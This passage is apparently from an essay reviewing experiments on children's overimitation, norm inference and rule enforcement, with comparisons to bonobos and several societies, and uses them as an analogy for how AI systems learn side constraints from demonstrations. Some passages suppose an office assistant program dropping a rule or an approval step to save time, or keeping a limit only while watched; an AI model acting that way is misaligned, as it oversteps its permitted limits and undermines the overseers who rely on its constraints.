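Children's wish to affiliate, meaning to bond with the demonstrator or be like her, easily explains the copying but not the protests. Keupp and colleagues argue that to explain the protests, the theory would also have to assume that children think everyone ought to be like the demonstrator, and that nothing else in the theory supports this assumption.

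The affiliative account does better when it starts from groups instead of individuals. *Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation*, a 2025 paper, describes the account in terms of a deep-rooted motivation to belong to a social group. Someone who wants to belong to a group has a reason to care how its other members behave. In a 2012 study by Schmidt and colleagues, included in a survey by Brandl and colleagues, three-year-olds protested about broken game rules only when the culprit belonged to their own group. They protested about broken moral rules whichever group the culprit belonged to. Group loyalty clearly affected whom they corrected over a game, but conventions also apply only within particular groups, which is why a British driver does not expect people in France to keep to the left. In this version, the affiliative account largely matches the normative account on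 what the child believes, but gives a different explanation of why she cares.

There is less evidence that children overimitate simply because they like the demonstrator. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* found that children copied antisocial and prosocial demonstrators equally, and preferred the prosocial ones only once they knew more than one way to do the task. Neuroscience News' *Overimitation May Not Signal Social Bonding in Toddlers Just Yet* reports a study in which children aged 16 to 21 months overimitated very little, although they imitated in other ways. Their copying did not depend on a wish to affiliate with people like themselves. Overimitation may develop later because it depends on understanding conventions, but a social motive that develops later would explain these results equally well.

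The normative account explains the protests better than its rivals do, but it is less successful at explaining the copying, which was its original purpose. Children in the method condition were more likely to treat the useless action as compulsory, yet they copied it no more than children in the goal condition. Copying was so common that there was little room for an increase, so a smaller effect could have gone undetected. Even so, many children in the goal condition performed the action and did not object when the puppet left it out. Keupp and colleagues suggest that these children may have seen it as a personal mannerism that was still worth copying, like a footballer's dance after a goal. They also say that overimitation probably has several causes. The evidence supports the description of normativity as "crucial" in the paper's subtitle for the protests, but not for the copying.

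### Where the "ought" comes from

These results count against step 3 of the analogy, the claim that copying an action makes it binding. Children in the two conditions copied about equally but differed in how much they protested. The conditions differed in how the adult had presented the activity, so copying an action was not enough to make children treat it as a rule.

Children also enforce rules when there is nothing to copy. In a 2011 study by Vaish and colleagues, which Brandl and colleagues describe, a puppet said it did not like an absent puppet's drawing and tore it up. Three-year-olds protested more than when it tore up a blank sheet of paper. Nobody in the study had shown them how to treat other people's drawings, so they must have already known the rule. They could have learned it at home from being told off, from imitation or from seeing somebody upset.

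In the clock-hand demonstration, an adult says she is going to dax, then turns a clock hand and releases a marble. She never says that anyone has to dax. Apart from the preview, the demonstration looks the same in both conditions. A policy cloned from a film of it could learn to turn the clock hand, but it would have no example of objecting when someone else leaves out that step, because the adult never objects to anything. Without being shown or told to, the children treated the step as required and corrected someone who left it out.

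Children are selective about which actions they treat as rules. In *Young children attribute normativity to novel actions without pedagogy or normative language* (2011), Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello showed children new actions without normative language such as "this is the way it goes". They varied whether the adult addressed the child as a teacher would and, according to Brandl and colleagues, whether she acted as though she recognized the action ("I will do that now, yes") or seemed to make it up as she went along. Children protested more when a puppet departed from an action the adult had seemed to recognize, but addressing the child as a teacher would made no difference. This is sensible, because an action that an adult already knows is more likely to be a custom than one she has just invented. The result also helps to answer the objection that children protest because the puppet's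 actions don't match its words, since the puppet had not said it would do anything in particular.

Children may need even less than this to infer a norm. *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (Schmidt and colleagues, 2016) reports that three-year-olds inferred a norm when the adult had done nothing to indicate one, in words or in behavior, and then enforced it when other people "broke" it. Schmidt and colleagues call these children "promiscuous normativists", a phrase similar to one Keupp and colleagues had used for the children who protested even in the goal condition. A child who infers rules this readily will learn many real customs that nobody has explained, but will also sometimes correct people for breaking rules that do not exist.

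## Experiments on when children copy less

Children who infer a rule from a single action still don't copy everything they see, and the conditions under which they leave out a step are evidence of why they copied it. If they mistakenly believed the step was causally necessary, they should stop copying it when shown that it does nothing. If they wanted to please the demonstrator, they should copy it less once she has left. If they took the step to be a rule, they should keep copying it in both cases, and also when doing so is inconvenient.

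### Copying at a cost

In 2016 Keupp and four co-authors showed children demonstrations that included a useless step. The step was sometimes harmless, as in most experiments, and sometimes destroyed a valuable object that belonged to someone else, which gave children a good reason to leave it out. They also varied whether the demonstration looked like a convention with its own proper method or just a way to get a result.

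Children often copied the step when it was harmless, but significantly less often when it destroyed something. This counts against a purely causal explanation, because a child who was sure the step was necessary would not have expected to succeed without it. Even so, the children copied the destructive step more when the demonstration looked like a convention. They also criticized other people less for leaving out the step when it was destructive. This is the most telling result, because the children seem to have thought the damage was a good enough reason for anyone to skip the step, not just themselves.

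In that experiment, copying disadvantaged somebody else. Zhao, Fong and colleagues (2023), in *Do children imitate even when it is costly?*, tested what children do when copying disadvantages them. They point out that in nearly all studies copying takes a child only a little time and effort. They list seven exceptions, including Keupp's. Children copied less faithfully in five of these and kept copying in two, one of which was the race against the orangutan puppet.

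In the new task, 67 children aged four to six watched a video of an adult who put four marshmallows in a square, laid six craft sticks across them and used two more sticks to lift a fifth marshmallow on top. The adult then put that fifth marshmallow in a bag. The children knew they could take home whatever they bagged, so a child who copied exactly would get one marshmallow out of five. The experimenter told some children that the adult was building a tower and others that the adult was collecting marshmallows. Another 30 children had the same materials but saw no video.

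Over two rounds, both groups that had seen the video reproduced about 18 of the 24 actions, compared with about three for the children who had not. Only 14 percent of the tower group and 19 percent of the collecting group took all ten marshmallows, compared with 40 percent of the children who saw no video. Zhao and colleagues argue that children in the collecting group adapted the method to get more, but 14 and 19 percent are not very different. The children who took everything had built the tower about as faithfully as the others and then pulled it apart, so they lost no marshmallows by building it. The other children lost marshmallows by leaving the finished tower alone, and some of them may just have been shy about taking sweets in front of their parents.

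### What else the demonstrator could have done

The best-known evidence for selective copying comes from a 2002 study in which Gergely, Bekkering and Király showed 14-month-olds an adult who bent down and turned on a light with her forehead. *What's Special about Human Imitation?* reports that infants copied her if her hands were resting on the table, but used their own hands if she had pretended to be cold and wrapped herself in a cloth that covered her hands. The usual interpretation is that infants assume an adult with free hands must have a reason to use her head, while one whose hands are occupied has no choice. Copying a method that works is not overimitation, but a child could reason the same way about a useless tap.

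*Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* reports a successful replication. Ten of 14 infants copied the head touch when the adult's hands were free, and four of 14 when they were occupied. But the researchers suspected that the unusual sight of an adult with her hands occupied distracted infants from what she did with her head. When they let infants get used to the sight first, 11 of 15 copied the head touch. Infants' reasoning about what she could have done does not explain this result, because her hands were just as busy as before.

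Another explanation is physical. An infant may need to lean on her hands to get her head down to the lamp, so she can match the posture of an adult whose hands are on the table, but not of one whose hands are inside a blanket. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* describes a test in which the adult kept her hands on the table, each holding a ball. Infants copied most in this condition and the hands-free one, even though holding the balls kept the adult's hands occupied. Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, reply that these results have other possible explanations. The original finding seems reliable, but it is weak evidence that one-year-olds reason about what an adult was free to do.

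### Who is in the room, and who knows a shorter way

*Effects of Joint Action Observation on Children's Imitation* describes a 2011 experiment by Nielsen and Blank in which older children, aged four and five, saw two ways of opening a box, one efficient and one with useless steps. They were more likely to include the useless steps if the adult who had demonstrated them was in the room, and tended to use the efficient method when alone. They had seen that the extra steps were unnecessary, so they were apparently performing them for the adult.

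The same 2025 paper also tested whether children copy more after watching two people work together than after watching one person alone. The study included 101 children aged three to six in Vienna and Budapest. One adult or a pair opened a large wooden box and, along the way, touched the top of it with a stick, which did not help to open it. This useless action was copied by 49 percent of children after a joint demonstration and 58 percent after an individual one, which was not a significant difference. The researchers had expected more copying after the joint demonstration, because people who act together often put up with inefficient movements to stay coordinated, and because shared actions look like customs. The test may have missed such an effect, because children in the joint condition had to start the useless action themselves while an adult partner sat and waited, and they may have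 thought that she was hesitating.

Neuroscience News reported on a study of 73 toddlers who overimitated at low rates. Their preference for people like themselves did not predict how much they copied. The researchers measured this preference by whether a toddler reached first for a toy that a woman on a screen seemed to be offering or for one from a robot. That is a crude measure of wanting to belong, and the toddlers overimitated so little that there was little copying to predict. The researchers say that by four and a half, children who overimitate more tend to prefer children of their own gender and ethnicity, but they had not yet submitted that study for publication.

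A second demonstrator can reduce copying by showing a shorter way. *The role of social interaction and pedagogical cues* (Hoehl, Zettersten and colleagues, 2014) examined what elicits and reduces overimitation in preschoolers. In the two-stage version of the experiment, a child sees the long method and has a turn, then sees another adult go straight for the reward and has a second turn. *Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* reports that in earlier studies with this task, children copied significantly less after the second demonstration when both adults were equally communicative.

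Children who already know a shorter method are less likely to copy useless steps, but some still do. In *The interaction of social and perceivable causal factors in shaping ‘over-imitation’*, Burdett, McGuigan and colleagues (2018) cite several experiments, including one by Schleihauf, Graetz, Pauen and Hoehl, in which children who saw both methods tended to use the efficient one. They also cite studies in which children copied useless steps even after exploring the object for themselves.

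### A helper, a vandal and two kinds of copying

*Evidence for a dual-process account of over-imitation* used the two-stage design with one unkind demonstrator and one kind one. Sixty-one five-year-olds each sat coloring with three adults. One adult tore up another's picture and threw it away, and the third comforted the victim and gave her a new one. Then either the adult who tore the picture or the one who helped demonstrated how to get a marble out of a transparent box with a magnetic rod. She first clapped, pushed a lever, tapped the rod on her palm and pressed a button, none of which had any effect. After the child had a turn alone, the other adult used only the rod, and the child had another turn alone. A further 28 children saw no demonstration.

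On their first turn, the children performed an average of 1.6 of the four useless actions if the vandal had demonstrated them and 2.1 if the helper had. This difference was not significant. After the short demonstration, the averages fell to 1.0 and 1.2. Children who had seen no demonstration averaged 0.6.

The experiment tested the dual-process account, which tries to reconcile the causal and social explanations of overimitation. On this account, children quickly copy an action that looks as if it might work, such as pressing a button on the box, without thinking much about the action or the person. They stop and think when an action obviously cannot work, such as clapping, or when they learn that there is another way. Social motives, such as liking the demonstrator or wanting to follow a norm, play a role only after children have stopped to think.

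The main evidence for this is that children were far more likely to copy actions on the box than actions off it (an estimated 56 percent versus 10 percent). The gap is a little misleading, because half of the 28 children who had seen no demonstration pushed the lever anyway. The button is a fairer test because only three of those children pressed it, compared with 45 of the 61 who had just seen someone press it.

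The claim in the paper's title, that children prefer the helper once they know more than one solution, has less support. It rests on the second turn, when children who had learned the useless actions from the helper still performed significantly more of them than children who had seen no demonstration, while those who had learned them from the vandal did not. But a direct comparison of the helper and vandal groups found no significant difference, and the gap between their averages was larger on the first turn. Liking may have a small effect on both turns or no effect on either.

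Children may care more about what a demonstrator knows. Burdett and colleagues showed 165 children two adults using the box from Horner and Whiten's experiment, one with the long method and the other with the short one. Some children had first watched somebody teach the long method to the adult who then used it. The six- and seven-year-olds copied more useless actions if they had seen this lesson, and also if the box was opaque. Neither the lesson nor the opaque box made a difference to the four- and five-year-olds.

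Older children sometimes copy less selectively than younger ones. Moraru, Gomez and McGuigan (2016), in *Developmental changes in the influence of conventional and instrumental cues on over-imitation*, studied children aged three to six and found that the youngest overimitated only when the task looked like a convention, while the older ones often did so whatever the instructions. *Overimitation and faithful nonsense imitation of 4- to 7-year-old children* (2025) found that the changes with age depend on the task and the kind of useless action. Marin and colleagues warn that procedural details may unintentionally produce some of the effects in this field.

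### The probability that a step matters

A puzzle box makes it hard to say how much copying would be reasonable, because nobody knows what a child already believes about bolts and levers. Buchsbaum, Gopnik and colleagues, in *Children’s Imitation of Causal Action Sequences*, got around this in 2011 by using unfamiliar toys and controlling the evidence. They compared what children did with a Bayesian model, which starts with a probability for each hypothesis and updates it as evidence comes in:

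p(h | d) ∝ p(d | h) × p(h)

Here h is a hypothesis about which sequences of actions make the toy play music, and d is what the child has seen. The term p(h) is the probability of h before the child sees d. In this model, p(d | h) is 1 if h fits d and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose an adult performs actions A, B and C, and a toy plays music. Then she performs D, B and C, and it plays again. The sequences that start the music might be ABC, DBC, BC, C or any combination of these, which gives 16 possible combinations, 13 of which fit the evidence. If all 16 are equally likely beforehand, and a child picks at random among the sequences that work under each remaining hypothesis, the child should choose BC and C about 28 percent of the time each, and ABC and DBC about 21 percent each, despite never having seen BC or C performed alone. If the toy had stayed silent after DBC, that would have ruled out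 DBC, BC and C, leaving only ABC.

Children do not start with all combinations equally likely, so the model has two adjustable numbers. The probability that a hypothesis includes a sequence *a* containing |*a*| actions is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p) × e^(−β(|*a*| − 2)))

A low p means the child expects few sequences to start the music. A high β means she expects longer sequences to matter, because adults don't usually do things for no reason. The values that best fitted the children's behavior were p = 0.1 and β = 1.4. These give a three-action sequence a 31 percent chance of being one that starts the music, a two-action sequence 10 percent and a single action 3 percent. A child with these expectations starts out inclined to copy everything, but evidence can lead her to copy less.

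In the first experiment, 81 children aged roughly three and a half to nearly six saw an adult who said that she didn't know how the toy worked and tried out five sequences. In a second experiment, another 27 children saw one of the same sets of sequences, but this time the adult said that she knew how the toy worked and would show them. The table gives the number of children who made each kind of first attempt, with a plus sign where the toy had played music:

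| Demonstration | Sequences | A full working sequence | BC only | C only | Something else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ABC" | ABC+, DEC, ABC+, EDC, ABC+ | 20 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| "BC" | ABC+, ADC, DBC+, AEC, EBC+ | 10 | 7 | 0 | 10 |
| "C" | ABC+, ADC+, DBC+, AEC+, EBC+ | 8 | 0 | 8 | 11 |
| "BC" from a teacher | same as "BC" | 14 | 0 | 0 | 13 |

When the first action varied and the music still played, a quarter of the children left it out. When only action C stayed the same, some children performed only C. If they had automatically registered every deliberate action as a cause, they should have copied all three actions each time.

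With the teacher, nobody shortened the sequence to BC, although the actions and the music were the same. Buchsbaum and colleagues explain this by adding a term to the model for how the adult chose her actions:

p(h | a, e) ∝ p(e | h, a) × p(a | h) × p(h)

Here *a* is the demonstrated sequence and *e* is whether the music played. An adult who is guessing chooses at random, so p(a | h) is the same for every hypothesis and doesn't affect the child's inference. A helpful teacher chooses a sequence that will lead the child to the right answer. If BC were enough, she would probably have shown BC alone, so the fact that she kept using three actions is evidence that all three matter. Likewise, someone who watches a cooking instructor warm the bowl every time has more reason to warm it than someone who watches a flatmate experimenting.

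The model's predictions correlated with the children's choices at 0.93 in the first experiment and, with the same two numbers, at 0.99 in the second. These correlations are high, but they come from only a few proportions. Nearly half of the children with the teacher also did something that the model rules out, such as combining the actions in a new order. Copying all three actions is also not strictly overimitation, because nobody can see why squeezing a toy would or wouldn't start the music.

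Every hypothesis in this model is about what makes the music play. A learner with no concept of a right way to do things could still copy more from a teacher than from someone guessing, and drop a step as evidence against it built up. Selective copying alone therefore does not show that a child understands norms.

### Working out whom a rule covers

Children can use similar reasoning to work out how far a rule extends. In *Rational learners and parochial norms*, Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023) showed 480 adults and 120 children aged five to eight an island with two invented groups, the Hibbles and the Glerks. The same proportion of each group wore ribbons. The experimenter pointed out four ribbon-wearers, all from one group, and said of each, "This is against the rule." Participants then judged whether a ribbon-wearer from the other group was also breaking the rule.

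If the rule covers everyone, all four examples are unlikely to come from a small minority. In the Bayesian model, the likelihood of the evidence is (1/size)^n, where size is the share of the population that the rule covers and n is the number of examples. If the group makes up 20 percent of the island, each example is five times as likely under a rule for that group alone as under a rule for everyone, and the four together are 625 times as likely. If the group makes up 80 percent, the four together are only about 2.4 times as likely. A learner who began with no preference between the two rules would give the wider one a probability well below 1 percent in the first case and 29 percent in the second.

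Adults and seven- to eight-year-olds responded to group size. When the group they had seen was the minority, the older children limited the rule to that group in 33 percent of trials, compared with 18 percent when it was the majority. Five- and six-year-olds mostly applied the rule to everyone in both cases. Participants of all ages extended the rule far more than the model predicted. Even when the four offenders came from the minority, 28 percent of adults, 38 percent of the older children and 66 percent of the younger ones judged that a ribbon-wearer from the other group was breaking the rule.

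Partington and colleagues conclude that people can learn rules for particular groups without any built-in tribal bias, and may even have the opposite bias. This fits the protest experiments, in which three-year-olds enforced rules on very little evidence. But the participants in the island study did not copy anybody. An adult told them there was a rule and pointed out who was breaking it, so they only had to work out whom it applied to.

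### How firmly a copied step binds

The steps children copy bind them less strongly than a side constraint would. Many children drop a step once the demonstrator has left, or after seeing a shorter method once. A rule against reading a colleague's mail would be little use if an office assistant program dropped it as soon as somebody showed it how much time reading the mail would save.

Some of these cases count more against the analogy than others. A child who drops a step after learning that it does nothing may never have thought of it as a rule, in which case the child hasn't abandoned a rule. Dropping the step when the adult leaves is more worrying, because a limit that holds only under observation is a poor safeguard. But some conventions, such as table manners, apply only in company, and a person who ignores them when alone can still accept them.

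In Keupp's 2016 experiment, children stopped copying when the step would destroy someone else's property. One good explanation is that they were weighing a convention against a more serious norm. Of these experiments, this one looks most like children abandoning a norm because following it would do harm, but they may still have accepted the convention, just as a driver who crosses a solid white line to avoid a cyclist still accepts the rule about the line. This explanation also accounts for why the children criticized others less for leaving out the destructive step, and why they were still more willing to perform it when it looked like part of a convention.

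If the reply is right, copied steps can be genuine norms that other reasons can outweigh. Whether a learner follows such a norm then depends on what else the learner cares about. These children cared about somebody's property. A machine that had learned the same convention but gave most weight to finishing its task could weigh the convention against the task in the same way, and drop the convention for a much worse reason. A closer test would set the copied step against something the learner wants for itself, and the few experiments that have done this with children have had conflicting results.

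## Comparisons between species and societies

Most of the children in these experiments grew up in Europe, North America or Australia, where adults spend years showing them how things work and correcting their mistakes. That upbringing might help to explain why a child turns a copied step into a rule, and so might being human. Comparisons with children who grow up elsewhere, and with apes, give some idea of what a learner needs besides the demonstration itself.

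### Bonobos and hand movements

Clay and Tennie, in *Is over-imitation a uniquely human phenomenon?*, tested 46 bonobos at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo and 72 children aged three to five at a science museum in Birmingham, England. They chose bonobos because these apes are more attentive to and tolerant of one another than chimpanzees are, and so seemed more likely to copy.

Clay and Tennie criticized Horner and Whiten's 2005 experiment because its chimpanzees already knew how to use sticks. A chimpanzee that poked the useless hole might have learned only where to put the stick, not how to perform an action. Clay and Tennie therefore used hand movements that did nothing to the box. In one condition, a person rubbed the top of a small wooden box with the back of the hand, rotated a wrist in the air beside it, then opened the box and handed over the treat. In another, the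 person traced a cross on the lid with a finger and then traced the groove around the box, movements bonobos occasionally make anyway. After three demonstrations, the learner received a replica that would not open. Clay and Tennie hoped that apes whose usual methods failed would try what they had seen.

Of the 53 children who saw the useless movements, 42 copied at least one. None of the 19 children who saw the box opened without them made any. No bonobo copied anything. The bonobos pounded, bit, kicked and shook the box, and ten gave it back to the experimenter. The children made the useless movements before they tried to pry the box open, so they were not copying as a last resort.

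Clay and Tennie accept that the bonobos may have been unable to copy, unwilling, or both. There is some evidence that apes are unable to copy actions. In *Untrained Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes schweinfurthii) Fail to Imitate Novel Actions*, Tennie, Call and Tomasello (2012) rewarded a trained chimpanzee for performing actions in front of others, and all but one of the observers failed to copy even familiar actions. An animal that has trouble matching another's movements will not copy useless ones, whatever it thinks of them. Another possible explanation is that the bonobos watched a human, while the children watched a member of their own species. The chimpanzee study makes this explanation less likely, since a chimpanzee demonstrator did not help there, but it does not rule it out for bonobos.

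Upbringing seems to matter too. According to Clay and Tennie, apes trained or raised by people sometimes copy actions, though *What's Special about Human Imitation?* describes the evidence for copying new actions as scant. Clay and Tennie left such apes out of their study because they wanted to know what apes do without human help. Froese and Leavens add that young apes in the wild have few arbitrary customs to learn, so copying pointless actions would benefit them little.

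The bonobo study shows that a sociable, motivated animal can watch a successful demonstration three times and ignore its useless steps. It doesn't show that apes have no norms, because it didn't test whether bonobos object when someone leaves out a step. A policy trained by behavioral cloning would probably copy the useless steps, as children do. If bonobos ignore these steps only because they are bad at copying movements, the policy already has the ability they lack. But if they ignore them because they don't understand them as part of how one opens the box, the policy could copy the steps and still lack that understanding.

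### Copying in the Kalahari and the Congo Basin

In 2010 Nielsen and Tomaselli compared children in Brisbane with children from San (Bushman) communities in the Kalahari. The San children copied a useless action on an average of 2.88 of three boxes and the Brisbane children on 2.50, not a significant difference. Nielsen and Tomaselli had expected the San children to copy less, because San adults seldom teach children how to handle objects. Only 16 children saw the demonstrations. Because the boxes were opaque, some of the copying may have been ordinary caution.

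A second experiment, with 62 San children aged 2 to 13, largely removes that doubt. Ten of them worked out how to open all three boxes by hand before any demonstration. After watching an adult use the long method, all ten copied the useless action on every box. In *Where Culture Takes Hold*, Nielsen, Mushin and colleagues later extended the comparison to Aboriginal Australian children and again found little difference from city children.

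Nielsen and his co-authors suggested that overimitation might be universal. Berl and Hewlett (2015), in *Cultural Variation in the Use of Overimitation by the Aka and Ngandu*, thought this was premature, because the San and Aboriginal communities had decades of contact with Western societies and some access to schools. They went to the Central African Republic to test the Aka, who are rainforest hunter-gatherers, and their farming neighbors, the Ngandu. A local man performed four useless actions on a transparent box, such as tapping its sides, and then used a metal tool to take out a piece of bubble gum. Nineteen Aka and 20 Ngandu children aged four to seven watched him, as did ten Aka adults.

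Among those who got the gum, 60 percent of the Aka children emulated, leaving out every useless action, compared with 15 percent of the Ngandu children and 11 percent of the Aka adults. In similar British studies, no child of that age emulated, and the Aka children's rate was closer to that of British two-year-olds.

These percentages come from very small groups, including 15 Aka children and 13 Ngandu children. The Aka children also performed fewer useless actions than the Ngandu children on average, but the difference was not significant, and six of the 15 Aka children copied something. The study is reasonable evidence that Aka children overimitate less than children elsewhere, but it doesn't show that they never overimitate.

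Berl and Hewlett suggest that schooling may be the most powerful explanation, because schools and school-educated parents teach children to learn by following a teacher. The Ngandu have had a primary school for at least 40 years. But none of the Aka adults in the study had been to school, and nearly all copied useless actions. Schooling may lead children to overimitate earlier, but adults evidently can overimitate without it. McGuigan, Gladstone and Cook (2012) report in *Is the Cultural Transmission of Irrelevant Tool Actions in Adult Humans* that overimitation also increases with age in Western samples, so the Aka may simply start later.

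Another possible explanation is that the Aka treat one another as equals regardless of age, which gives a child less reason to assume that an adult's way is the proper one. Berl and Hewlett first trained a Ngandu man to demonstrate to the Aka, but many Aka children, especially girls, were so deferential to him that they declined to take part. This shows that they could be deferential, though not toward other Aka. It is impossible to say whether they would have copied him more closely.

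Teaching cues don't seem essential either. Wang and Meltzoff (2020), in *Imitation in Chinese Preschool Children*, tested 210 four-year-olds in Xuzhou, in eastern China. Copying depended on whether the children had already handled the objects, but not on whether the adult smiled, made eye contact and spoke warmly. Wang and Meltzoff had predicted this, reasoning that Chinese parents rely less on such signals when they teach. But the experiment had no Western group, so it is hard to tell whether Chinese children differ from others or the signals were just weak.

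### A gap between boys and girls

Copying was much rarer in a French and Serbian study. Frick, Clément and Gruber (2017), in *Evidence for a sex effect during overimitation*, gave 208 children aged 5 to 12 a pipe cleaner, a piece of string and a tall jar with a reward in a small bucket at the bottom. To get the reward, they had to bend the pipe cleaner into a hook. Of the 141 who failed, 80 then watched an adult circle the jar with the string, which achieved nothing, and bend the pipe cleaner. Only 22 of them (28 percent) copied the circling. The children had just failed at a practical problem, the useless step involved a separate object, and the adult had asked them to retrieve the reward. Any of these could have focused them on retrieving it.

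Country made no significant difference, but sex did. Seventeen of 38 boys circled the jar, compared with five of 42 girls, and this gap, which nobody had predicted, appeared in both countries. Frick and colleagues found no clear precedent in earlier studies, although about 60 percent of those had not reported on sex. They suggest that boys pay more attention to every object that might be a tool, and so were more likely to pick up the string. If they are right, the gap has little to do with norms, which is a good reason not to treat a child's rate of copying as a measure of how readily the child learns rules.

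### Enforcement in eight societies

The analogy requires children to hold other people to what they have learned, as well as to copy. In *Children across societies enforce conventional norms but in culturally variable ways*, Kanngiesser, Schäfer and colleagues studied 376 children aged five to eight in three cities (La Plata, Leipzig and Pune) and five rural communities in Africa and South America. Each child learned to sort blocks by either shape or color from a video in which a man said in the local language, "This is how you play this game." The child then watched two other children play, first one who had learned the same rule and then one who had learned the other rule and so seemed to be making mistakes.

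Across the eight societies, children intervened about 3.5 times as often when the other child seemed to break the rule as when the child did not (95 percent interval 2.3 to 5.4). Children among the Haiǁom of Namibia, who until recently were mobile hunter-gatherers, intervened most, and children in Leipzig intervened least. Kanngiesser and colleagues had expected the biggest effect in the cities and the smallest, or none, among the Haiǁom. Leipzig was also the only place where the estimates for the two situations overlapped, so the evidence for enforcement was weakest in the kind of sample psychologists have mostly relied on.

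In all five rural communities, children correcting one another were more likely to give orders, such as "Don't do it", than to mention the rule, while city children did both about equally. Counting only normative wording, as some of the puppet studies did, might have led to the wrong conclusion that rural children cared less about the rule. Interventions were much rarer when both children followed the same rule, which bossiness alone would not explain. However, the mismatched partner always came second, so some children may also have become bolder with practice.

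These children learned the rule from words, so the study shows that children in very different societies enforce conventions, but not that they enforce whatever they copy. The study and the Aka results together suggest that copying and enforcement may not be linked. Aka children, who come from a hunting and gathering people, copied relatively little, while children from another people with a similar history enforced a rule more than any other group in the study. But these were different peoples doing different tasks, so a proper test would measure copying and enforcement in the same children.

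### An inherited norm psychology or a taught one

If children everywhere enforce conventions, one possible explanation is that people are born with a capacity for it. The philosophers Chandra Sripada and Stephen Stich set out the standard version of this view in 2006, and Heyes (2023) argues against it in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*. Sripada and Stich propose two inherited mechanisms that deal specifically with norms. The first detects signs that a norm exists, identifies what it requires and passes this information to the second. The second stores the norm, makes the person want to comply with it for its own sake, detects violations and makes the person want to punish them. On their account, the norms a child acquires depend on where she grows up, but the mechanisms are the same everywhere.

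Supporters point out that every known society has norms, that three-year-olds protest about mistakes in a new game, and that people follow norms even when they gain nothing, as when they tip at a restaurant they will never visit again. In experiments, people pay to punish cheats who have done them no harm.

Heyes, a psychologist at Oxford, accepts most of these facts but not the conclusion. She defines normativity as complying with norms, enforcing them and commenting on them, and argues that two kinds of process produce this behavior. The first kind consists of general learning processes, which humans inherit, share with many other species and use for many other purposes. The second consists of explicit ways of thinking about rules, which each child builds from reasoning and an understanding of other minds by interacting with other people. She calls the result a "cognitive gadget". Reading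 is similar in that adults read quickly and automatically because somebody taught them, not because humans evolved a specific mechanism for reading.

The evidence in this section does not settle the dispute. Heyes (2022), in a preprint of the same paper, points out that the presence of norms in all societies does not imply that people inherit special mechanisms for them. All societies also correct their children, so her account would predict universal enforcement too. The protests of three-year-olds are harder for her account to explain, because the children infer rules so quickly and from so little, but by that age a child has heard an enormous number of corrections at home. Apes differ from children in both genes and upbringing. Those raised by people may copy more, but Clay and Tennie do not report that any of them enforces a rule. Variation between societies is also weak evidence, because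 both sides expect children to learn different norms in different places. *The social learning and development of intra- and inter-ethnic sharing norms* reports that societies diverge more in how generously children share from about the age of seven to ten, which fits either account. To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare children who have received very different amounts of correction, and it would be unethical to raise a child with none.

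The two accounts differ on what a machine lacks. If Sripada and Stich are right, children inherit a readiness to look for norms and care about them, and a network trained to copy people starts without it. More demonstrations of the same kind might not make up for this, and developers might have to design a substitute. A machine could still learn norms, because the way humans acquired an ability does not rule out other ways of acquiring it. If Heyes is right, the machine lacks social training. It would need experience of correction, explanation and argument about rules, as well as examples of people following them. Reading about other people being corrected might supply some of this experience, but children are usually corrected themselves.

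### Copying for a result and copying as ritual

In 2022, Heyes also published the bifocal stance theory, with Rohan Jagiello and Harvey Whitehouse, to explain why people both preserve traditions faithfully and keep inventing better ways to do things. They propose that a learner can approach the same demonstration in two ways. In the instrumental stance, she treats the actions as a means to a result, so she copies what seems useful and feels free to drop or improve the rest. In the ritual stance, she treats the actions as the way her group does things, so she aims to copy them exactly. People switch between the stances according to the situation, and overimitation belongs mainly to the ritual one.

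Hoehl and colleagues draw a similar distinction between the instrumental and social functions of imitation. In an experiment that Wang and Meltzoff describe, an adult made a bead necklace and touched each bead to her forehead before threading it. Children copied the touching only if they heard something like "everyone here always does this." The theory also fits the low rate of copying in France and Serbia, where the task was plainly a practical problem.

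The ritual stance explanation fits less well with the experiment by Keupp and colleagues, in which presenting an action as a method increased protest but not copying, although nearly all the children copied anyway. The explanation also risks being circular. If psychologists infer the ritual stance from a child's close copying, they cannot then use the stance to explain that copying, so they need separate evidence of it, such as protest. The ritual and instrumental stances can also mix. Hoehl and colleagues describe the cargo cults of Melanesia, whose members built wooden planes and drilled with wooden bayonets in imitation of Europeans. Members said they did this to persuade their ancestors to send goods, so the copying was both ceremonial and meant to get a result.

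The theory implies that a machine would need to tell which stance a demonstration calls for. Suppose an office assistant program learns from records in which a clerk reformats each invoice, asks a colleague to approve it and then pays it. A later version looking for a faster method should be free to drop the reformatting but not the approval, yet the record of the clerk's actions doesn't distinguish between the two. A new employee would probably learn the difference from her colleagues' reactions after skipping the approval once.

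## Experiments on copying restraint and rule-breaking

Overimitation alone cannot show that imitation passes on side constraints. A child who taps a lid before opening a box adds a step the goal doesn't require, whereas following a side constraint means leaving out something that would help. Children would also have to copy other people's restraint, and psychologists were testing whether they do decades before anyone used the word "overimitation".

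### Forbidden toys and films

In the usual experiment, an adult forbids a child to play with some attractive toys or watch a film, then leaves the child alone with the temptation. Before being left alone, the child watches someone else in the same position keep or break the rule.

In early experiments, children seemed to copy rule-breaking more readily than restraint. In 1967 Stein found that children who had watched someone yield to temptation yielded more themselves, but that watching someone resist made no clear difference. In 1977 Bussey and Perry reported evidence that children do copy resistance, though their paper's title still called this an "elusive effect". The effect may have been hard to find partly because many children obey for a few minutes anyway. Watching someone resist can't make those children more obedient, but watching someone yield can easily make them less so.

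*The effect of observation of model behavior on the establishment and stability* (1978) reports a clearer success. Boys of preschool age and in second and third grade watched other children on television resist playing with forbidden toys. Left alone, they broke the rule less than boys who had seen no demonstration, and the difference remained when the researchers tested them again a week later. In most experiments of this kind, the child is allowed to do something else, such as play with other toys, so a child who seems to copy restraint may just be copying what the demonstrator did instead. These boys could not have been doing that, because they had nothing else to play with.

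Berger (1981), in *The Resistance to Temptation Paradigm with Modeling*, reviewed earlier experiments and concluded that children copied demonstrators who kept a rule as well as those who broke it. Researchers had tried to strengthen the effect, with mixed results, by methods such as having children rehearse the rule or showing them what happened to the demonstrator afterwards. Berger reviewed only studies of children, but Stumphauzer (1969), in *Increased Delay of Gratification in Young Prison Inmates Through Imitation*, reported a similar effect among young prisoners, who became more willing to wait for a reward by imitating peers who waited.

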